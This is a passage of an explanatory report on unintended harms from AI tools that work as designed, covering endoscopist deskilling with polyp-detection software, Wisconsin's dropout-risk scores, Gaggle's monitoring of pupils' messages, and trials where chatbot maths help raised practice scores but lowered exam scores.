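Any loss of skill has to be weighed against what the software adds. The largest study comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and compared 42 facilities randomly chosen to receive the software first with 97 that did not receive it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others.

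This result also addresses a doubt that the Polish study raised about earlier trials. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Mori suggested that doctors in those trials might have performed worse than usual without AI because they were also using it with other patients, which would make the benefit of AI look larger than it was. In Poland, for example, the detection rate was 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. In the second period it was 22.4 per cent without AI and 25.3 per cent with it, so AI appears to raise detection if one looks only at that period. At the VHA, doctors at the comparison facilities had no AI to get used to, and the facilities with AI still improved on their own earlier results.

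The VHA study does not show how well doctors at the facilities with AI software could work without it. The researchers had no data on which colonoscopies used the software, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much.

Elsewhere, experienced doctors have gained less. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a randomised trial in five German private practices, where ten endoscopists found adenomas in 34.5 per cent of patients with AI and 32.9 per cent without it. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that each endoscopist had performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but the trial had only 914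 patients, and its researchers estimated that confirming such a small gain would take more than 6,000 patients in each group. The software seems to have worked well, with a false-positive rate of 2.2 per cent.

Nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer. Henry and East argue that a high detection rate probably protects patients because it reflects a thorough search. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making the search more thorough, so the rate may predict cancer prevention less well once doctors use AI. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled trials of the program used at the VHA and found more adenomas overall but no significant increase in advanced ones.

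The software can also lead to unnecessary treatment. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which does nothing to prevent cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association has declined to recommend for or against the software because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths is so uncertain.

### Lost skill or lowered attention

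Osmani doubted that doctors could lose a skill built up over 28 years in just three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change for other reasons in so short a period. They think doctors who are used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes lowered attention more than lost ability.

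Doctors can miss adenomas because they search less carefully, though they can still recognise them, or because they have lost the skill and miss them even when trying hard. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which several of the commentators cite, endoscopists moved their eyes over less of the image when they had AI, apparently because they were waiting for the boxes to appear. The experiment does not show whether this habit continues after the software is switched off.

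Real loss of skill probably takes longer. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The Norwegian results fit lowered attention better than lost skill, since attention can recover quickly but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. They also fit the possibility that those doctors never lost anything. Researchers could test for lost skill by showing recorded colonoscopies to doctors who use AI regularly and to similar doctors who never have, and asking both groups to search as carefully as they can. If the regular users still missed more adenomas, they would probably have lost some skill.

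A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor was paying less attention or had lost skill. Reminders or a second look at the bowel may be enough to correct lowered attention, but a doctor who has lost skill needs practice.

Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. When software reliably flags polyps, doctors can spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. If so, results should be better with AI on. At the Polish centres, detection with AI on was no better than before and may have been worse, so there is little sign that the doctors used the saved effort well.

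### When deskilling matters

Weaker unaided skills harm patients when the software is not available. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems as possible causes. A hospital may also decide to stop using a product, as Zhou's did after a three-month trial found no benefit. If its doctors depend on the software by then, patients will be worse off than if the hospital had never tried it.

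The VHA's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the software would have to be off to cancel out its benefit. Suppose the doctors' detection rate without AI had fallen by 6 points, as it did in Poland, from 50.7 to 44.7 per cent, while their rate with AI was 54.9 per cent. Overall detection would drop below its old level only if the software was off in more than about 41 per cent of colonoscopies. A hospital that nearly always has it running would still have a higher detection rate than before, although patients examined during a breakdown would be worse off. In Poland, even constant use would not have brought detection back to its earlier level.

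Doctors also need their own skills while the software is on, because they have to reject false marks and find what it misses. At the VHA, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues did not count these lesions, but they accept that deskilling could affect detection of them more than detection of adenomas, because the lesions take more mental effort to find.

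Some doctors think that old skills can safely disappear. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need that skill, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

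Chehade's argument is persuasive where a new method also handles the emergencies that once required the old skill. He is describing his own experience, though, and refers to "many" complications rather than all of them. Polyp-detection software has not yet replaced the old skill in this way, because when it fails or misses something, the only substitute is a doctor who can find polyps unaided. Dominitz compares the software to blind-spot indicators in cars, which drivers may come to depend on but which might also prevent accidents.

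Hospitals can keep the software and still protect doctors' skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking detection rates with and without AI separately, to catch any decline, and scheduling regular practice with the software switched off. If the software helps, patients examined during that practice lose its benefit. Practising on simulated cases avoids this.

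## Flagging pupils at risk: dropout scores and message monitoring

American schools use early warning systems to predict which pupils will fail to finish high school, and monitoring programs to search pupils' writing for signs of self-harm or violence. A correct flag from either can help a pupil, but it can also change nothing or make matters worse. Schools have no standard treatment for pupils in trouble, whereas a doctor removes an adenoma within minutes when polyp-detection software correctly marks it. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless somebody acts, for example by providing a tutor or financial support.

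### Wisconsin's dropout scores

By 2015 more than half of US public schools had an early warning system. Wisconsin launched its own, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), in 2012. Each year it scored middle-school pupils from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating on time, within four years of starting high school. Machine-learning models calculated the score from more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school. These included attendance, suspensions, test scores, changes of school, race, sex, disability, family income and figures for the whole year group. The state trained new models every year on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew.

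The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, explains that a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. The system also gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. With a 3-point margin, any pupil scoring below 75.5 was therefore labelled high-risk.

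The department described the score as a "starting point for inquiry". It advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require them to. Counsellors mainly used the labels to sort new pupils at the start of high school, and each school decided what help to offer.

### How accurate the scores were

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the dropout scores of about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pupils.

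| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The tool was working as intended even though most of the pupils it labelled high-risk graduated on time. The state had set its threshold so that a pupil with a 75 per cent predicted chance of graduating counted as high-risk. The label correctly identified pupils who were more likely than others to fall behind, but a teacher who took it to mean that a pupil would drop out would usually have been wrong. On-time graduation is also only a proxy for staying in school, since a pupil who needs a fifth year counts the same as one who leaves for good.

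The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, although an early study of the system had estimated 0.86. But they were badly wrong as probabilities. About 80 per cent of White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated on time, as did about 80 per cent of non-White pupils with a score of about 60. By the department's own description of the score, the rates should have been about 35 and 60 per cent. Schools may have helped some pupils because of their low scores, but the effect that Perdomo and colleagues estimated for the label is far too small to explain the 45-point gap for White pupils.

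Perdomo and colleagues call the error benign for the population as a whole, because schools only needed to know who was at greater risk. The error mattered more between groups, because a school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to miss graduation, and pupils from better-off families before poorer pupils at equal risk.

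False alarms can fall unequally on different groups even when a high-risk label is right equally often in each group. In 2019–20, about 94 per cent of White pupils and 75 per cent of Black pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose that in both groups the label catches half of those who will not graduate on time, and that 30 per cent of the labels are right. Among 1,000 White pupils, 60 will not graduate on time. The system labels 100 pupils, of whom 70 will graduate on time, so 7 per cent of the 940 on-time graduates get a false alarm. Among 1,000 Black pupils, 250 will not graduate on time. The system labels 417, of whom 292 will graduate on time, so 39 per cent of the 750 on-time graduates get a false alarm.

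In this example, a Black pupil on course to graduate is five times as likely as a White one to be labelled high-risk, although the label is equally reliable for both. The gap comes from the difference in graduation rates, so correcting the scores would not remove it. These false alarms do little harm if the label brings extra tutoring, but if it leads teachers to expect less of the pupils, the false alarms harm Black pupils most.

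### Whether the label helped

To measure the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. A pupil with a score of 75.4 and one with 75.6 are almost identical, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If pupils just below the threshold later graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

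The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. The estimated rise for the moderate-risk label compared with the low-risk label was 2.2 percentage points, and that interval also includes zero. When the researchers included pupils up to two points from the line, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 percentage points.

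These figures reflect all the label's effects, including any change in how teachers saw the pupil. If the label had mainly lowered teachers' expectations, labelled pupils should have done worse, and there is no sign that they did. But the study did not measure teachers' attitudes separately, and a small net harm is still possible. The result also applies only to pupils near the cutoff, so it does not show how the system affected a pupil with a score of 30, who was at much greater risk.

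Equally accurate dropout scores could raise or lower the number of pupils who graduate on time, depending on the response to them. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, and the system labelled 11 per cent of them, or about 7,150, high-risk. By a rough calculation, if the estimated effect of the label held for all the pupils labelled high-risk, about 340 more would graduate on time each year. The confidence interval runs from about 140 fewer to about 830 more.

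Randomised trials of other early warning systems have also found little benefit. Perdomo and colleagues cite a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. The schools had found it hard to put the system into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

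*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports better results at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. A likely reason is that the programme included advice for students, whereas Wisconsin gave schools a label and left them to decide what to do with it. But university students also differ from 14-year-olds in many ways, which may explain some of the gap.

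### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Even if extra help works, Wisconsin may not need individual scores to decide who should get it. Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on data from about 160,000 pupils. One used all the available data, and the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then used each model to pick the 11 per cent of pupils at greatest risk from another 40,000. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked by the other model.

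Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. Few pupils in either group are almost certain to graduate without help, so if help adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating, it can do so in both groups. Helping 7,150 pupils would then produce about 360 more graduates, whichever model picked them.

That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for everyone. About 2,790 of the pupils picked by the full model would miss graduation without help, compared with 2,290 of those picked by the school-based model. If help instead enabled one in ten of these pupils to graduate, the full model would lead to about 280 more graduates and the school-based model to about 230. But pupils picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help graduate. The researchers found no evidence that the label's effect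 differed by sex, race or income, but their estimates were too imprecise to show much.

The school-based model does well because poverty and dropping out in Wisconsin are concentrated in a few schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of the pupils who leave without a diploma, and over 90 per cent of the pupils at those five qualify for free or cheaper lunches. A state that selects schools for support can also offer help that no pupil could receive alone, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that this approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

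The school-based list misses some struggling pupils in good schools. About 10 per cent of the pupils in the test were not on it even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with a very different make-up, such as New York City.

Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the state's Department of Public Instruction said it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils. It told schools to rely on local data in the meantime.

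### Software that reads pupils' messages

Monitoring software can bring an adult to a pupil within minutes, whereas it takes years to find out whether a dropout score was right. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 US school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. A machine-learning program scans what pupils write or search for on school laptops and accounts, day and night. When it finds possible signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, they phone the school, and in rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the pupil.

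Other products have fewer safeguards. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils online. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said a human team reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock.

It is hard to tell whether these products work correctly, because the companies don't publish their rates of false alerts, but some schools have kept their own records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to records obtained by the Associated Press (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Homework set off more than 200 of the false alarms. In one case the software flagged photographs by members of a photography class as containing nudity and deleted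 them from the pupils' accounts. The school called the pupils to the principal's office, where some could show from their own copies that the software was wrong.

These false alarms were ordinary errors that did harm, and better software could prevent some of them. Lawrence later adjusted its settings to reduce them. The records don't include pupils in danger whom the software missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

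### Correct alerts that led to harm

A 2023 arrest in Tennessee is harder to classify. After friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, she replied in an online chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

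The software had correctly found words that read as a threat, but her mother says the context showed there was no danger. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room for judgement after the alert. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, which is to catch problems before they become police matters. If so, the school and the law are primarily responsible. But a company that sells to schools in a state with such a law can foresee that some of its alerts will be reported to the police.

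In other cases the software seems to have been right about the pupil. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Another Durham pupil wrote something private for a mental health assignment after the teacher, who did not know the school was trying out Gaggle, promised confidentiality. Gaggle passed the writing to school officials. The board stopped using the software in 2023. In Vancouver, Washington, Bryan and Lurye found at least six pupils whose alerts may have revealed to school officials that they were gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria.

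These pupils may have needed help, and a more accurate program would still have flagged them. They were harmed because of who learned what they had written. Vancouver's schools added to the harm by accidentally giving the reporters links to almost 3,500 sensitive documents that included pupils' names and had no password protection. Gaggle now requires an account to view such screenshots after 72 hours.

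The police can also become involved when the concern is a pupil's mental health. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require a mental health examination if a person poses a risk to themselves or others. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. Some of the 72 may have been close to suicide, and the examination could have saved their lives. The published figures do not show how many were, or how the children fared afterwards.

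Monitoring also affects pupils the software never flags. A girl in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods, once she knew about Gaggle. A Vancouver counsellor said pupils find ways around the software when they learn it is flagging them. A school may then see fewer alerts and conclude that its pupils are doing better, when they have only stopped writing where the software can read it.

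In Lawrence, nine current and former pupils sued the school district in August 2025. They say the monitoring violated the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. Several were student journalists, and they allege that the district never honoured a promise to exempt their work. The district let its $162,000 contract with Gaggle end that summer, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district then switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change.

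The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims against the school board and two administrators but let both constitutional claims against the district continue. She also ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees because it was slow to release records. A jury trial is due in January 2027. The pupils' case does not depend on the false alarms, because a search can be unconstitutional even if it finds something real.

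### The case that monitoring saves lives

Schools and companies have a serious argument for monitoring pupils' messages. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counsellor, who receives three or four alerts a month, said families often do not know their child is in trouble until the school calls. In another district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that staff would read them. A former superintendent saw this as the pupil's way of asking for help. Some staff find false alarms useful because they give a counsellor a reason to meet a pupil for the first time.

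Patterson adds that a school may be liable if a pupil makes a threat on its computers and nobody acts. He argues that pupils who want to express themselves freely should do so elsewhere. That is reasonable for pupils who have their own computer, but those with only a school laptop cannot easily follow the advice.

The evidence that monitoring saves lives consists of stories like these. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The reported harms are mostly individual cases too, so nobody can say how common either the benefits or the harms are. Suicide is also rare enough that a single district could not tell from its own figures whether the software had prevented any.

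Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, told the reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. A fair evaluation would therefore compare monitoring with hiring another counsellor, but nobody seems to have done one.

### What a flag is worth

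The value of an alert depends on its accuracy and on the effect of the response. If p is the share of alerts that are right, B is the average effect of the response on pupils who are in danger, and C is its average effect on those who are not, then the average value of an alert is p × B + (1 − p) × C.

Suppose a school measures these effects in good days gained or lost over a pupil's life. The table uses invented effects to compare three responses. A third of the alerts are right in one column, roughly as in Lawrence, and all are right in the other.

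| Response | Effect on a pupil in danger | Effect on a pupil not in danger | Average if a third of alerts are right | Average if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk with a counsellor | +10 | −1 | +2.7 | +10 |
| No response, because no staff are free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Police visit and forced examination | −3 | −10 | −7.7 | −3 |

Perfect accuracy makes the counsellor's talks far more valuable, because the counsellor sees only pupils who need them. It adds nothing if nobody responds to the flags. If the response harms even the pupils who are in danger, perfect accuracy reduces the harm but cannot make the response beneficial.

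If the police visits also saved one life for every 1,000 pupils in danger, and each life saved was worth 20,000 good days, or about 55 years, the effect on a pupil in danger would rise from −3 to +17. The average would still be −1 if a third of the alerts were right, but it would be +17 if all of them were, so in this scenario more accurate software would turn a harmful programme into a useful one. To estimate such effects, a school would need to record what staff did after each alert and how the pupil was some months later. School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they do not track whether the software works.

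## A maths assistant that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

Pupils choose to use chatbots, unlike the dropout scores and monitoring software that schools impose on them. By mid-2025 up to 84 per cent of US high-school students were using AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. Even when a chatbot answers a homework question correctly, the pupil may learn less than by struggling with the problem alone, and the school will not find out until it sets a test without the chatbot.

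### An experiment in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PNAS published the study in 2025. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher went over a topic, and pupils worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both scores counted towards pupils' grades.

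The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The first group practised with only their textbook and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to tutor the pupil and to "follow the student's instructions carefully". The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimates in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

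| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, a loss of 5.4 marks (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 10). In a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, the loss was 3.5 marks. The harm is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Because each exam came directly after practice, nobody knows how long the harm lasted.

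### Hints instead of answers

Teachers at the school supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on responding to them. Its instructions were to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with the smallest useful hint and never give the full solution. One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil who asked GPT Base for the answer would typically get a solution, while a pupil using GPT Tutor would get a question about what they knew of the slopes of parallel lines, and a warning if they took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

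Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages and spent about 13 per cent longer on the program. By the fourth session their most common kind of message was an attempted answer. But they did no better in the exam than pupils with only books. The confidence interval ran from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The study does not establish why. GPT Tutor told pupils whether an answer was correct, so some pupils may have guessed until they got it right, which would raise practice scores without teaching them much. A hint could also include the next step, which may be the hardest part of a problem. The pupils with books had just had a lesson and were solving problems themselves, which is already a good way to learn maths. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out in Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (2026)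 that the team tested only one tool, with fairly simple instructions.

### Whether wrong answers caused the loss

The researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. The method was wrong in 42 per cent of its replies, and only the arithmetic was wrong in 8 per cent.

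GPT Base was following its instructions when it gave an answer. Nobody had stated an error rate for it, so the definition of correct functioning doesn't determine whether it worked, but few schools would accept a maths tutor that was wrong half the time. The case is an example of harm from a working tool only if pupils would also have lost marks with an assistant that was always right.

To test whether GPT Base's wrong answers had misled pupils, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to its practice version. If so, exam scores should have fallen most on the problems where GPT Base had made the most errors in practice. Wrong methods had no statistically significant effect on exam scores, so the researchers concluded that scores fell mainly because pupils had used the program as a "crutch".

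They estimate a loss of 3.5 marks out of 100 on the exam problem if GPT Base always got the practice version right. The loss grows by 2.9 marks if it always used a wrong method, and by 9.9 if it always made an arithmetic error. At the actual rates of 42% for wrong methods and 8% for arithmetic errors, the total is 3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9), or about 5.5 marks, which is close to the overall result. By this rough estimate, errors explain about a third of the loss, and the rest would have occurred even if the assistant had made no errors.

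However, the confidence interval for the 3.5 marks runs from a loss of about 9 to a gain of about 2. The data therefore don't rule out errors as the cause of the whole loss, and The Hechinger Report, an education news site, was right to say they may have contributed.

The evidence that pupils copied is stronger. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils who read the solutions should have found the arithmetic errors easier to spot. Most pupils with GPT Base either asked for the answer or pasted in the question. The trial shows that an unreliable chatbot can harm learning, but only suggests that a reliable one can too.

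### Trials with more reliable assistants

In two experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), American adults recruited online solved fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the correct solutions, which largely removed the problem of wrong answers, and a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave participants three more problems. A third experiment used reading comprehension.

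| | People analysed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three without being able to do fractions. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

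In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

These experiments are better evidence about effort than about learning. The participants could already do simple fractions, their pay did not depend on their answers, and the task took about 15 minutes. Some may have lost patience when the help ended. In the second experiment, extra skipped questions could account for up to half of the gap.

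A trial by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, tested whether 52 software engineers learned Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Most of the engineers were junior, and all used Python but were new to Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

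Engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of those without AI, although Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The 17 per cent loss in Turkey was relative, so the effect on the engineers was proportionally larger even though the figures match. The AI saved them only about two minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference.

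The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the task and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned this skill. Among those with AI, scores varied with how they used it. Four engineers who let the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent, while two who let it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65. These figures are only suggestive, because the groups were small and the engineers were not randomly assigned to them.

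Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary schoolwork, using ten years of records from the online maths program ALEKS. They compared word problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. FutureEd discusses the study in "Faster Completion, Less Learning" and warns that one study is not enough to establish how much AI is harming learning. Such records cover far more pupils than an experiment can, but they give only indirect evidence of who used AI.

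### AI help that improved learning

AI can also help people learn maths. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a randomised study from 2024, covered 274 people and four areas of maths. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, and those given no help by about 2 per cent. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

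The comparison group partly explains why this result looks so much better than the Turkish one. People stuck on a problem with no help can gain a lot from almost any explanation, whereas the Turkish pupils without AI had a textbook, notes and a lesson they had just heard. A school considering an AI tutor needs to compare it with whatever its pupils would otherwise use.

More recent work suggests that the activity around the AI matters. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who built, tested and repaired their own programs in a guided workspace scored 68 on a later test, compared with 61.5 for those with an ordinary chatbot and 49.8 for those with a chatbot acting as a teacher. *AI Cosmos* reports only the difference between the highest and lowest scores as significant, but the low score with the chatbot teacher is a reason not to assume that a program will teach well because it behaves like a tutor.

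*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, found that AI mentoring could help students manage their own learning when it was designed not to supply answers. The result is promising, but it is not a gain in exam scores. More capable models may not be enough either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

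### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice with whatever help they have, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they can do later without that help. Performance can rise while learning falls, because help that makes practice easier may also remove the effort that produces learning. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, call obstacles that improve learning "desirable difficulties".

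A pupil's solved practice problem has little value beyond what the pupil learned by solving it, whereas performance may matter most to an engineer with a deadline, because working code is useful even if its author learned nothing. Practice scores are a reasonable proxy for learning as long as pupils do the work themselves. When an assistant supplies the answers, the scores no longer reliably reflect learning, much as cost did not reliably reflect illness in the hospital algorithm because patients had unequal access to care.

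A company that judged GPT Base by correct answers and satisfied users would have found no reason to withdraw it. Practice scores rose by almost half. The spread of practice scores also narrowed, so weaker pupils seemed to be catching up, but the spread of exam scores did not narrow. In surveys after each exam, pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than pupils without AI. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, but they had not. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time for access to AI than pupils who had not used it.

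Making GPT Base more accurate could make the harm harder to notice. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of 36 marks on practice problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. Practice scores would then be about the same for both products, even if pupils who used GPT Base still did worse in the exam.

AI companies' usage data have the same weakness. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that they cover tasks and outputs but not whether users get better at doing the work alone. Fan proposes linking the data, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Until somebody does this, there is no good evidence on whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations.

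### Doctors who never acquire a skill

A medical student who asks a program for a diagnosis can skip the reasoning in the same way. Medical educators call the result never-skilling, the failure to develop an ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from mis-skilling, in which people absorb an AI's errors into their own practice. The experienced endoscopists in Poland may have undergone deskilling, the loss of an ability they already had, but a never-skilled trainee has no earlier ability to recover.

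Gaps in skill are harder to detect in trainees who have always worked with AI. The Polish researchers could compare doctors with their own past results, but these trainees have no results from before they used AI. A hospital would have to compare them with others who learned without it, and that group will shrink as the tools spread. Supervisors are unlikely to notice a gap in everyday work, because they cannot tell how much of a correct diagnosis came from the program.

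Never-skilling would matter most when the AI is wrong. Hospitals rely on doctors to catch its mistakes. The engineers in Anthropic's trial fell furthest behind on a comparable skill, diagnosing faulty code, and inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong AI ratings of mammograms. Medical students may also not learn when to trust an AI's output and when to check it (Cottingham, 2026).

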